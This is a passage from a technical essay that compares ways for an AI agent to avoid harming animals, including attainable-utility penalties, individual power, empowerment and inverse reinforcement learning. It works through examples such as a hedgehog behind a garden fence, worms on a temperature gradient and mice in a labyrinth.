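| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

To generate the single goal, Turner and colleagues let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it had seen into one number, and used that number as the reward. They describe the goal as randomly generated, but it reflected how the agent's surroundings tended to vary and was not drawn from all possible goals. When they used a random projection of the screen instead, side effects fell by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly on the others.

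Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, whereas in the small grids more goals had meant fewer side effects. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not explain it. They also tested the agents in the same environments they had trained them in. The results show that an uninformed penalty can work in a complicated world, but they are weak evidence that random sampling is the reason.

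### A fixed penalty in changing seasons

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limits of the original method. It requires optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

Overman and Bayati illustrate the problem with λ in a wildlife simulation. An agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. Harm is the number of creatures in the cell the agent enters. Each auxiliary goal is to avoid harming one of the species, so the goals are not random. They compare a fixed λ of 0.2 with a method that raises λ after a harmful step and lowers it after a harmless one, aiming for harm in 22.5% of steps.

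In a 70-step summer run, the agent with the fixed penalty caused more harm than the adaptive agent (88 against 61) and had a longer maximum wait (24 steps against 14). In winter, the fixed-penalty agent stood still for up to 33 steps and visited 19 cells, while the adaptive agent visited 36. The adaptive agent caused more harm in winter (55 against 19), but Overman and Bayati consider this the correct trade-off because it explored more and earned more reward. People who care about the creatures may disagree. Adjusting λ also requires somebody to observe the harm.

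### Measuring the hedgehog's abilities instead

Later work has mostly still focused on the AI agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) averages changes over several auxiliary utilities, one of which can measure whether the agent's off switch still works.

A theorem in the SafeLife paper shows how much this matters for a fence. Suppose an agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two trips takes k steps. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, its attainable utility in the two states then differs by at most

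(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

If γ = 0.9 and a robot can put up a fence in one step and take it down in one step, the fence changes the robot's attainable utility by at most 1, on a scale that runs up to 10. This limit does not apply to the hedgehog's loss, because the hedgehog cannot take the fence down.

To protect the hedgehog, we have to replace the robot's values with the hedgehog's:

penalty = (1/N) Σ max(0, Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(outcome))

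N is the number of auxiliary goals, and Vᵢ is the value the hedgehog would get if it pursued goal i. Only losses count here, as in the garden example.

As with empowerment, the robot needs to know which actions the hedgehog can take and what they lead to. For attainable utility, it also needs a model of how the hedgehog would pursue each goal. Turner's agents could learn their own Q-values by practising, but a robot cannot practise in a hedgehog's body. It can watch hedgehogs, but this mostly yields data on goals that hedgehogs have. There may be no record of a hedgehog trying to reach a randomly sampled goal, such as standing in the south-west corner of the lawn.

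The earlier successes also aren't evidence that the method works for another individual's abilities. Those experiments showed that wedging a crate into a corner or destroying a pattern reduced how well the acting agent could achieve many goals, but they did not test whether random goals attributed to a second individual reflect what matters to that individual.

### Does preserving random goals preserve the true one?

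Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that preserves its options for arbitrary goals will often preserve them for the correct goal, even if it knows nothing about that goal. When applied to an animal, the argument depends on four premises, each of which is open to doubt.

One premise is that the values of different goals rise and fall together. This is plausible for injuries. A hedgehog with a broken leg is worse at reaching food, water and nearly everywhere else, so the damage would show up in almost any sample of goals. But a fence blocks only the goals behind it. The premise is therefore most plausible for harms to the animal's body and least plausible for the loss of a single resource.

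The argument also requires the sample to give enough weight to goals like the true one. If each of the 13 cells the hedgehog can reach in two steps is equally likely to be a goal, the feeding bed gets 1/13 of the weight, and five random draws include it about a third of the time. All five goals lie outside the northern area 16% of the time, in which case the northern fence incurs no penalty.

A third assumption is that the animal can pursue each goal optimally, since Turner's Q-values describe the best possible pursuit. If a fence has a gap at the far end, a perfect planner loses only the time it takes to walk round, but a real hedgehog may never find the gap. The calculation would then understate the harm to the hedgehog.

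Turner and colleagues were willing to accept some losses because the designer would notice the mistake and correct the reward function, and they aimed to keep that correction possible. This helps the hedgehog little unless somebody notices that it has stopped eating. Even then, it goes without food until the fence is removed.

### Capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham offer a measure, written for humans, that addresses the assumption of perfect pursuit. A goal g is a set of states in which somebody's wish counts as fulfilled. The *capability* to reach it from state s is

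- C(s,g) = 1 if s is one of the goal's states
- C(s,g) = 0 if s is not a goal state and nothing more can happen
- C(s,g) = γₕ · E[C(s′,g)] otherwise

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over what the person would do to reach g, what the robot and everyone else would do, and chance. Capability is the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal. The discount γₕ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a delay reduces capability.

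*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

The exponent ζ ("zeta") sets how strongly the measure favours reliable goals over uncertain ones. A person who can reach either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of individual power at any ζ. If chance decides between the two goals whatever the person does, each capability is ½, and individual power is 0 bits at ζ = 1 and −1 bit at ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 and suggest 2, partly because the score when chance alone decides is then as far below zero as the score for free choice is above it.

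The logarithm and the exponent follow from a list of conditions, such as the requirement that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. The discounting in the capability formula has a weaker basis, because the conditions allow other forms and the paper uses the simplest. The paper also combines the figures for individuals into one for a population.

At the loose gate, the hedgehog can stay on this side for certain, or push and get through half the time. With one goal for each side and no discounting, its capabilities are 1 and ½. At ζ = 1 its individual power is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.32. Heitzig and Potham prove that in one-step cases like this, a fully rational agent's individual power at ζ = 1 is never below its empowerment. At ζ = 2 its individual power is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits, which matches its empowerment only by coincidence. If pushing worked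 90% of the time, individual power at ζ = 2 would be 0.86 bits and empowerment 0.76.

The measure can account for limited rationality because capability depends on the behavioural model. Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling a person as a mixture of habit and imperfect choice, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen. For an animal, this is a clear improvement on assuming that it pursues goals perfectly. If the model predicts that a hedgehog will push at a fence instead of walking round it, the hedgehog's capability to reach the food is 0, even when a route exists.

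The measure can also rise when options are removed. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person who wants one of k options picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With e^β = 11 and ζ = 2, ten options give 1.60 bits of individual power and twenty give 1.43, because the extra mistakes outweigh the extra choice. Heitzig and Potham see this as a reason for an assistant not to overwhelm people with options. If the same model were used for a hedgehog, a robot could close ten of the hedgehog's twenty routes without penalty, because the closure would count as a gain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that their results about individual power apply to real people only as far as the behavioural model is accurate, and we know much less about how hedgehogs make mistakes.

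Some goals also cannot be expressed as a state to reach. A prey animal may want to stay out of a predator's sight all night, and whether it succeeds depends on everything that happens until morning. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle such cases by defining goals over whole sequences of states.

### Thirteen goals for one hedgehog

Each of the 13 cells the hedgehog can reach in two steps is a goal. Its moves always succeed, it takes the shortest path, and there is no discounting. Without a fence, its capability for every goal is 1, so the average is 1. The northern and southern fences each put four cells out of reach, which cuts the average to 9/13, or 0.69.

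If a finished fence earns the robot 3 points, the robot builds neither fence when λ exceeds 9.75. As with empowerment, no value of λ makes it build the southern fence but not the northern one.

Killing the hedgehog makes all 13 goals unattainable, so the average falls by 1, a little over three times the loss from a fence. With λ at 9.75, the robot would kill the hedgehog for a task worth 10 points. Under the corresponding empowerment penalty, the task had to be worth more than about 21 points. Relative to the penalty for a fence, the penalty for death is even smaller with an average than with a logarithm.

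Individual power also uses a logarithm, and in this example it equals empowerment exactly. Every capability is either 1 or 0, so raising it to the power ζ changes nothing, and the sum is the number of reachable cells. That gives log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits without a fence and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with either fence. The match requires γₕ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow and Heitzig and Potham do not. It also requires Klyubin's version of empowerment, which counts the cells where the hedgehog can end up, whereas Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count distinguishable paths, of which there are 25. With γₕ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, either fence reduces individual power by 0.50 bits instead of 0.53.

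So the designer has added a set of goals and a model of how the hedgehog pursues them, but gets the same number as before. Because the goals carry no information about the hedgehog, the robot cannot use them to work out which fence matters.

Comparing the goals one at a time can detect a change that leaves the total the same. Suppose the southern fence already stands and the robot moves it to the north side. The hedgehog can reach nine cells before and nine after, so neither its empowerment nor its individual power changes. Krakovna and colleagues criticise empowerment because an agent could replace one reachable state with another without changing the total. A penalty that sums the loss for each goal separately counts four lost cells. But the penalty would be just as large if the robot moved the fence from north to south and gave the hedgehog its food back.

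### What counts as one goal

Drawing goals at random is not entirely neutral, because the designer first has to decide what to draw from. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a condition called symmetry, meaning that swapping outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. Under any symmetric distribution, the two fences cause the same expected loss, because each leaves nine of 13 outcomes available.

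The size of that loss depends on the distribution. Suppose each cell gets a random reward between 0 and 1, as in Turner's grids, and the hedgehog collects only the reward of the cell where it ends up. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so a fence lowers the expected value from 13/14 to 9/10, a drop of about 3%, compared with 31% with one goal per cell. When rewards are spread over all the cells, the hedgehog can usually find another cell nearly as good, but it has no substitute when only one cell will do. An animal that needs food is closer to the single-cell case.

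The penalty also depends on the map. If the map divides each of the four southern cells into four smaller ones, and the hedgehog can reach all of them, there are 25 goals. The northern fence now removes 4 of them and the southern fence removes 16, so the penalty for fencing off the grass is four times the penalty for fencing off the food. Heitzig and Potham warn about this distortion, which arises when some goals come in many more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to make every state in the robot's model of the world a goal. The designer then doesn't have to choose the goals separately, but the result depends on how finely the model divides the world.

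Goals can also concern the animal's body instead of its location. Suppose the hedgehog's state records whether it has eaten, drunk and rested in its nest, and it has done none of these yet. In two steps it can do one of the three or none, so four bodily states are possible. With one goal for each state, the northern fence cuts average capability from 1 to ¾ and individual power from 2 bits to 1.58. The southern fence reduces neither. Unlike on the finer map, the northern fence now causes the larger loss, because the designer chose the goals already knowing that eating matters and where the food is.

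Even then, uniform sampling gives the goal of staying hungry as much weight as the goal of eating. Adding pain to the description makes this worse. Suppose the loud tool hurts the hedgehog for both steps. The hedgehog could reach four pain-free states before and can reach four painful ones now, so its individual power is 2 bits either way. A goal-by-goal penalty would count the loss of the four pain-free states. But it would also penalize the robot for switching off a tool that somebody else had left running, because the hedgehog could then no longer reach the painful states. To avoid that, the designer must weight some goals more than others, based on either the hedgehog's behaviour or welfare science.

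## Inferring an animal's goals from its behaviour

A designer who wants to weight an animal's goals can start by observing its behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the rewards that would explain recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns high rewards. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested when introducing the method that it could help model human and animal behaviour, because such models are difficult to specify.

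### One track, many rewards

Suppose a garden camera records the hedgehog on 100 evenings. It heads for the feeding bed on 60 of them, for the water on 30 and for its nest on 10. Most models assume that an animal usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't:

P(option i) = e^(βRᵢ) / Σ e^(βRⱼ)

Rᵢ is the reward of option i, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The hedgehog chose food twice as often as water, so β(R_food − R_water) = ln 2, or 0.69. The recordings determine only this product, so the inferred difference in reward depends on the β that the designer assumes. Food is worth 0.69 more than water if β is 1, and 1.39 more if β is ½.

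The robot's decision can depend on the assumed value of β. Suppose the northern fence leaves water as the hedgehog's best remaining option, building the fence earns the robot 3 points, and λ is 3. The penalty is 2.08 points at β = 1, so the robot builds the fence, but 4.16 points at β = ½, so it doesn't, even though the hedgehog's behaviour over the hundred evenings is the same in both cases.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) state in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* that infinitely many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. Researchers narrow these to one by adding assumptions, such as a fixed β or a preference for simple reward functions. These assumptions make the calculation possible, but they are not evidence about the animal.

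The animal's beliefs are also unknown. A hedgehog that ignores the feeding bed may not like the food, or it may believe the bed is still empty after a week when nobody filled it. Both explanations predict the same track, but in the second case a fence takes away food that the hedgehog would have eaten once it found out the bed had been refilled. According to the trade publication HealthExec, the researcher Xaq Pitkow thinks that animals sometimes have wrong beliefs about their surroundings but still try to get the best long-term outcome given those beliefs. A model that assumes the animal's beliefs are correct would wrongly attribute the resulting behaviour to a preference.

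### Five phases with a worm

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the method to *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. Worms raised at a constant temperature later seek out that temperature if they had plenty of food there, and avoid it if they had none.

The model separates steering from drifting. A moving worm cannot turn instantly, so some of its path reflects momentum and not preference. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

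π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) · e^v(s′)

where p is the probability of that move if the worm doesn't steer, and v(s′) is the value of ending up in s′. Suppose an unsteered worm would be equally likely to get warmer or colder, and the real worm gets warmer three times out of four. Then warmer is worth ln 3, or 1.10, more than colder. But if the worm was already heading up the gradient and would have got warmer three times out of four anyway, the same record reveals no preference at all. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020), which extends this kind of model to groups, interprets steering as the cost an animal is willing to pay to depart from its drift.

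The work had five phases:

1. Yamaguchi and colleagues recorded the worms. In each assay they placed 80–150 worms, raised at 20°C, in the middle of a plate that was warmer at one end. The three gradients ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C and 20 to 26°C.
2. They chose what counts as a state, settling on the temperature and its rate of change. They left out the worm's position because a worm cannot tell where on the plate it is.
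3. They modelled drift by assuming that a worm keeps going in roughly the same direction, with random fluctuations.
4. They tracked individual worms for 60 minutes and calculated the temperatures each one had experienced.
5. They searched for the value function that made the recorded moves most probable.

The last phase needed a *smoothness constraint*, which penalises value functions that assign very different values to neighbouring states. In simulated data with a known value function, the constraint reduced the error on fresh data by 88%. The justification is that animals act similarly in similar situations. This seems reasonable for a worm on a temperature gradient, but less so for a hedgehog whose nest is a metre from a badger's, since one spot is safe and the other is dangerous.

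For fed worms, the estimated value was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C the worms favoured warming, and above it they favoured cooling. They also tended to travel along lines of constant temperature. A model that included the rate of temperature change predicted their next states significantly better than one that used temperature alone, and simulated worms that followed the estimated values gathered around 20°C, as the real worms had. The model did not account for sharp turns, which contributed much less data than gradual ones.

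For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it. A penalty based on the fed worms' goal would therefore penalise a robot for moving starved worms away from 20°C, but not for trapping them there. An inferred goal may hold for only one bodily condition, so the designer has to record the animal in several conditions and find out which one it is in now.

The plates also contained no food. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that fed worms had learned to associate 20°C with food. If so, the model identified a cue for food rather than the food itself. A robot whose penalty was based on that model could remove all the food without being penalised, as long as the worms could still easily reach 20°C.

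A further experiment shows that a change in perception can look like a change in goals. When the researchers removed a type of temperature-sensing neuron called AFD, the worms headed for the cold, and the estimated value rose steadily as the temperature fell. In the calculation, this counts as a preference for cold, although the removal had altered the worms' senses. The researchers suggest that the worms could no longer tell whether warming or cooling was favourable.

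### Mice with more than one goal

Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted one unchanging goal to each group of worms. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the goal change over time. They used recordings, published by Rosenberg and colleagues in 2021, of two groups of ten mice exploring a dark labyrinth for seven hours. At each of the labyrinth's 127 locations, a mouse could stay, go left, go right or turn back. One group had restricted access to water beforehand and could drink from a port at one end point. The other group was not short of water and had no port.

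In their model, the reward at time t is a weighted sum of *goal maps*, each of which assigns a reward to every location:

rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ,ₜ · uₖ(s)

Here uₖ is the k-th goal map and αₖ,ₜ is its weight at time t, which changes gradually. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar journeys by the thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 and tested it on the other 40. Two maps were enough, one with a reward at the water port and the other with a reward at home. Water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds.

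Inferring the goals of thirsty mice required over a hundred journeys pooled from several animals, and a clustering step had removed the journeys that didn't resemble the rest. The result describes what a typical thirsty mouse wanted, but a garden robot may have to protect one particular hedgehog with unusual habits.

Later studies model changes in goals differently. Zhu and colleagues assumed that mice switch abruptly from one goal to another, and their model predicted the same mice's behaviour better than a model of gradual change did. They called the two goals "thirsty" and "tired". The second label is an interpretation, since a mouse may also go home because it has drunk enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) introduced SWIRL, a switching model in which the animal's past also affects its goals and decisions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral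 Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) instead describes behaviour as a continuous blend of several tendencies. Its method can recover rewards only when states and actions are discrete, as in a maze.

Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two water spouts over 64 sessions. Only one spout gave water, and the experimenters swapped it once a mouse was doing well. The model divided the mice's behaviour into three modes: "exploitation", in which they chose correctly 86% of the time, "disengaged" (64%) and "exploration" (56%). In the disengaged mode, they chose more or less at random after an error. The model assigns a reward function to every mode, so it represents even a lapse in attention as a goal. An impact penalty that used all three reward functions would therefore protect a mouse's ability to be disengaged.

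Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used a small neural network to estimate from a mouse's path so far which goal it is pursuing. Their data were 238 sequences of 500 steps from the ten thirsty mice. With three goals, the model identified water, home and exploration.

Sheng and colleagues measured accuracy by log-likelihood on sequences they had held back. Read as natural logarithms per move, their scores translate into the typical probability that each model gave to the move a mouse actually made:

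| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four moves | −1.39 | 25% |
| Sheng and colleagues' model, one goal | −0.87 | 42% |
| SWIRL | −0.73 | 48% |
| Sheng and colleagues' model, three goals | −0.65 | 52% |
| Sheng and colleagues' model, six goals | −0.52 | 59% |

Assuming multiple goals clearly improves predictions, but the data don't show how many goals the animals have. Sheng and colleagues tried up to six, and predictions kept improving. They chose three partly because those three had recognisable meanings, whereas Ashwood and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues had chosen two for the same animals. All three studies used the same recordings, so their agreement about water and home is not independent confirmation.

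Sheng and colleagues' method analyses complete recordings after the event, so a robot cannot yet use it to tell in real time which goal an animal is pursuing. A penalty would therefore have to protect all of the animal's usual goals at once.

In the most recent work, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the method beyond this labyrinth. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during each trial, and that the inferred rewards of mice in a different labyrinth changed as they learned it. A robot would therefore have to keep updating its estimates of an animal's goals, particularly if the animal is young or in a new place.

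### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

Many rewards predict the same moves, so a model that correctly predicts an animal's next move may still have inferred the wrong reward. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for evidence in the brain. They used 159 sequences of behaviour from mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards. Software had divided the behaviour into ten types, such as grooming and sniffing, and they treated the current type as the state and the next one as the action. The dataset also included a simultaneous recording of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward, from part of the striatum.

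The average inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3. This is some evidence for the method, since the model estimated the rewards from behaviour alone, but it means that one quantity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. Wu and colleagues had also chosen a skewed distribution for the rewards because earlier research had found that dopamine signals are skewed, so some of the similarity in shape came from prior knowledge. They don't claim that their method recovers the one true reward. Dopamine is also only a proxy for what matters to a mouse, and few people will record it in other animals, such as hedgehogs.

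### Animals outside the laboratory

Researchers have applied related methods to free-living animals, mostly to understand or predict their movements. Takemura, Suzuki and colleagues attached GPS loggers to gulls breeding on Kabushima Island in Japan (*Trajectories Prediction of the Black-Tailed Gull Using the Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They divided the surrounding area into 100-metre squares covering 12 types of land use, and estimated how strongly each type, or being near it, attracted the gulls.

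The highest weights went to "sea" and "other land", a category that includes ports, athletic stadiums and other places. These gulls eat food waste at fish markets, so ports may well have attracted them, but the map does not separate ports from stadiums. A robot using this reward map would treat the loss of either as equally bad. Takemura and colleagues call the lack of more detailed maps their biggest problem.

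Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2017), in *Learning from lions*, treat an animal as if a force were pulling it towards places of higher utility. They use its accelerations to locate attractors and repellers, so they don't have to choose land types in advance. In a test with four simulated agents, the method found both attractors without being given their locations. Cobb and colleagues then applied it to GPS tracks of lions in Zimbabwe, for which nobody knows the true utility function. *Identifying Sources and Sinks in the Presence of Multiple Agents* (2018) found several attractors in the tracks of Scopoli's shearwaters, a species of seabird. A designer who knows where an attractor is still doesn't know what the birds get there, or whether another place would serve the same purpose.

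Recordings of wild animals also have gaps, because the animals move out of sight and equipment fails. Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Can AI predict animal movements?*, used inverse reinforcement learning to fill such gaps. The filled-in stretches are not further evidence of the animal's goals, because the method generated them from the reward it had already inferred.

The labyrinth results carry over only partly to gardens. They suggest that when an animal has one pressing need, and researchers have a complete map and a hundred or more journeys, the method can find the place that meets that need. The experimenters knew every path a mouse could have taken through the labyrinth and had made the mice thirsty. A GPS track records an animal's position but not the alternatives it noticed, and an animal in the wild usually has several needs at once.

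### From inferred goals to a penalty

To use inferred goals in a penalty, the designer can give each goal a weight:

penalty = Σ wᵢ · max(0, Cᵢ(baseline) − Cᵢ(outcome))

The hedgehog's capability Cᵢ is the discounted probability that it reaches goal i if it tries. If the weights match its behaviour over the hundred evenings, they are 0.6 for food, 0.3 for water and 0.1 for the nest. With no discounting, the northern fence reduces the weighted total by 0.6 and the southern fence doesn't reduce it. If a finished fence earns the robot 3 points, any penalty weight λ above 5 stops it from building the northern fence but still lets it build the southern one. Penalties based on empowerment or uniformly sampled cells could not distinguish the two fences.

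However, these weights measure how often the hedgehog visits a place, which may differ from how much it needs that place. An animal may visit water briefly once a night and still die without it. At λ = 6, the penalty for fencing off the nest is only 0.6 points, so the robot would do it if the fence earned 3 points.

Using inferred rewards instead of visit frequencies doesn't solve this, because an animal that has just drunk shows little interest in water. Inferred rewards also don't determine how much an animal loses by dying. Ashwood and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The constant doesn't affect the penalty for a fence, since the hedgehog receives it with or without the fence. But a dead hedgehog receives nothing, so the constant changes the estimated loss from killing it. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every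 reward lowers that loss by 10, which could make death look like no loss. Recordings of ordinary behaviour can't determine the constant, so this penalty also needs a separate rule against killing.

An AI can handle ambiguity by keeping several explanations and averaging the losses, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do with possible value functions. In the earlier fence example, the hedgehog lost 0.69 if β was 1 and 1.39 if β was ½. If the two values are equally likely, the expected loss is 1.04. At λ = 3 the penalty is 3.12 points, slightly more than the 3 points the fence is worth, so the AI wouldn't build it. But averaging won't help if none of the explanations includes the hedgehog wanting food.

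### When the preferred thing was never there

Suppose the camera had recorded the same hedgehog in a garden with no feeding bed. Under the choice formula above, removing one option leaves the ratio between the others unchanged, so the hedgehog would go to the water on 75 evenings and to its nest on 25. The inferred weights would be 0.75 for water, 0.25 for the nest and zero for food. If somebody later put a feeding bed in the north of the garden, the robot could fence it off without penalty, however high λ was.

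The recordings wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model would fit all 100 evenings perfectly. More recordings from the same garden wouldn't help either, because the model could predict the next 100 evenings just as well.

The mice without a water port come closest to a real example. Their inferred goals were home and exploration, and the location of the other group's port was no more rewarding to them than the average location. A penalty based on this group would not treat water in the labyrinth as special. But these mice were also not thirsty, so the result could be due to the missing port, their lack of thirst, or both. A cleaner test would record thirsty mice with no port and then provide one.

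Models that attach rewards to locations are particularly vulnerable to changes in the environment, because they keep the reward they learned for a patch of grass even after somebody puts food on it. A model that attaches rewards to types of place, like the one for gulls, could learn about feeding beds from hedgehogs in other gardens, but it would still miss anything that none of those gardens contained. Farm animals are a hard case because a hen recorded in a bare cage has had no chance to show that it wants litter. Welfare scientists can use preference tests to find out whether animals want something their environment lacks, but only if somebody thinks to test for it.

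The robot can also create a poor environment itself. If it fences off the feeding bed and the designer then updates the weights from new recordings, the hedgehog will seem to have lost interest in food. The penalty for keeping the fence, or for building another like it, then falls to zero. To prevent this, the designer could exclude recordings made after the robot restricted the animal, or set a minimum weight for food.

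### What each proxy must know

Ashwood and colleagues' algorithm requires the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and the recorded journeys. Zhu and colleagues have a version that can infer rewards without those probabilities, but a robot would still need them to work out how a new fence affects the hedgehog. The table compares these requirements with those of the other proxies.

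| Proxy | Actions | Senses | Dynamics | Behaviour | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal empowerment | Everything the animal could do | Which outcomes it can tell apart | Where each sequence of actions leads | Not needed | Not needed |
| Effective empowerment | The actions in the behavioural model | Which outcomes it can tell apart | Where those actions lead | How likely each action is in each situation | Needed only if the behavioural model depends on them |
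| Attainable utility over random goals | Every action it could use to pursue a sampled goal | What it can notice while pursuing the goal | Where its actions lead, with and without the robot's change | How it would pursue goals it may never have had | A set to sample from, but not the animal's own goals |
| Attainable utility over inferred goals | What it did and what it could have done instead | What it perceived when it chose | Where its actions lead after the robot's change, and usually where they led during recording | Many recordings in varied conditions, and how consistently it chooses | Estimated from the recordings, with assumptions to choose among the rewards that fit |

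## When control and goal attainment come apart

On the garden's 13 cells, empowerment and individual power were equal because every cell the hedgehog could reach was also one of its goals. Real animals want only some of the things they can bring about, so a robot can raise an animal's empowerment while cutting it off from everything it wants. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how the two measures are related and how much they can differ. Their theorems concern a robot and one human, so the animal versions below are only illustrations.

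### A floor and a ceiling

A third quantity, *goal revelation*, links the two measures. Suppose somebody watches an individual's whole path without knowing its goal and then guesses the goal. Goal revelation is the information, in bits, that the path gives them:

Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s)

G is the goal, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the sequence of states that follows, and s is the starting state. With N equally likely goals, revelation can't exceed log₂ N. The main theorem is

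B(s) ≤ Rev(s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

E(s) is empowerment. I(A → ξ | s) is the information that the individual's modelled behaviour carries from its actions to its path, which makes it a form of effective empowerment. B(s) is a floor that depends on individual power I(s):

B(s) = log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) · log₂(N − 1), where c = 2^I(s) / N

H(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. At ζ = 1 and with no discounting, c is the average capability. The formula applies when I(s) is at least 0; otherwise the floor is 0.

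The floor follows from guessing that the individual's goal is whichever one its path fulfilled. If the individual reaches its goal with average probability c, this guess is right with probability at least c, which is possible only if the path gives at least B(s) bits of information about the goal. The ceiling holds because a goal can affect the path only through the individual's actions, and effective empowerment never exceeds empowerment.

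At the loose garden gate, the hedgehog's capabilities were 1 and ½, so c is ¾ and the floor is 0.19 bits. Revelation is 0.31 bits and empowerment is 0.32 bits. The hedgehog's individual power was higher than its empowerment, which is consistent with the theorem because the floor is a smaller number calculated from individual power. The floor rises when individual power does.

An observer may learn less than log₂ N bits about which of N goals an agent is pursuing, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour or different behaviours can produce paths that look alike. If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal. The same ambiguity limits inverse reinforcement learning.

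### Seven switches and four rooms

High individual power guarantees some revelation, and revelation requires at least as much empowerment. Neither guarantee works in reverse. To prove that high empowerment doesn't guarantee revelation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a hub with a board of seven switches and four adjoining rooms, each of which fulfils one possible goal. At each step the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot either lets the switches work and closes the rooms, or opens the rooms and freezes the switches.

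| Over three steps | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable paths | 8³ = 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability for each goal | 0 | 1 |

With the switches on, each step has eight distinguishable results, made up of seven flips and no change. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one, so there are 13 possible paths. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, and the person could never reach a goal.

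The result also holds if we count only final states, as Klyubin's original definition does. The switches can end up in 64 arrangements and the person in five places, so empowerment is 6 bits and 2.32 bits respectively. When we count paths, two switches are enough instead of seven, because they allow 27 paths in three steps.

Effective empowerment gives the better ranking if the behavioural model includes the person's goals. A person who only tries to enter rooms always fails when they are closed, so effective empowerment is 0 bits with the switches on and 2 bits with the rooms open. If the model instead assumes the person chooses at random among all 12 actions, effective empowerment is again higher with the switches on, at about 7.8 bits compared with 3.3 with the rooms open.

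*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a person a certain average reward. This seems to conflict with the switch example, but the theorem assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible rewards cover all states evenly. The example breaks both assumptions, because the rooms are closed and nobody cares how the switches are set. The paper also warns that pursuing one goal can reduce other options, as when a couple has a child and can travel to fewer places. A bird sitting on eggs also has fewer options, so a robot that put up a nest box might lower the bird's effective empowerment.

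As an animal version of the switch example, suppose a farm robot can keep a pig in either of two pens. One has locked gates and seven movable objects, each with two positions. In the other, the objects are bolted down, but four gates lead to forage, water, a mud wallow and a straw bed. If the pig can do one thing per step and the gates match the rooms, the figures are the same as in the table.

Moving the pig from the plain pen to the one with movable objects raises its empowerment by 5.30 bits, so a loss-only penalty is zero however large λ is. Moving it back incurs a penalty of 5.30λ. With average capability, the first move is penalized because it lowers the measure from 1 to 0, and the move back is not. Individual power falls from 2 bits to minus infinity on the first move, because the logarithm of 0 has no finite value. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring that every state fulfil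 at least one goal.

### An interface that delivers the wrong thing

A person's goal can be revealed without being attained, even when there are only two possible goals. Suppose a person has a button for each goal, and each button delivers the right outcome 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then swap the two buttons' outcomes, but the person still presses the same button for each goal.

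| | Correct buttons | Swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Capabilities | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 and 0 |
| Floor from individual power | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

An observer learns just as much from either version, since each outcome still corresponds to one goal. If the person presses once and has only these two buttons, empowerment is also 0.9 bits in both cases, because swapping what the buttons do doesn't change how much the person can influence the outcome.

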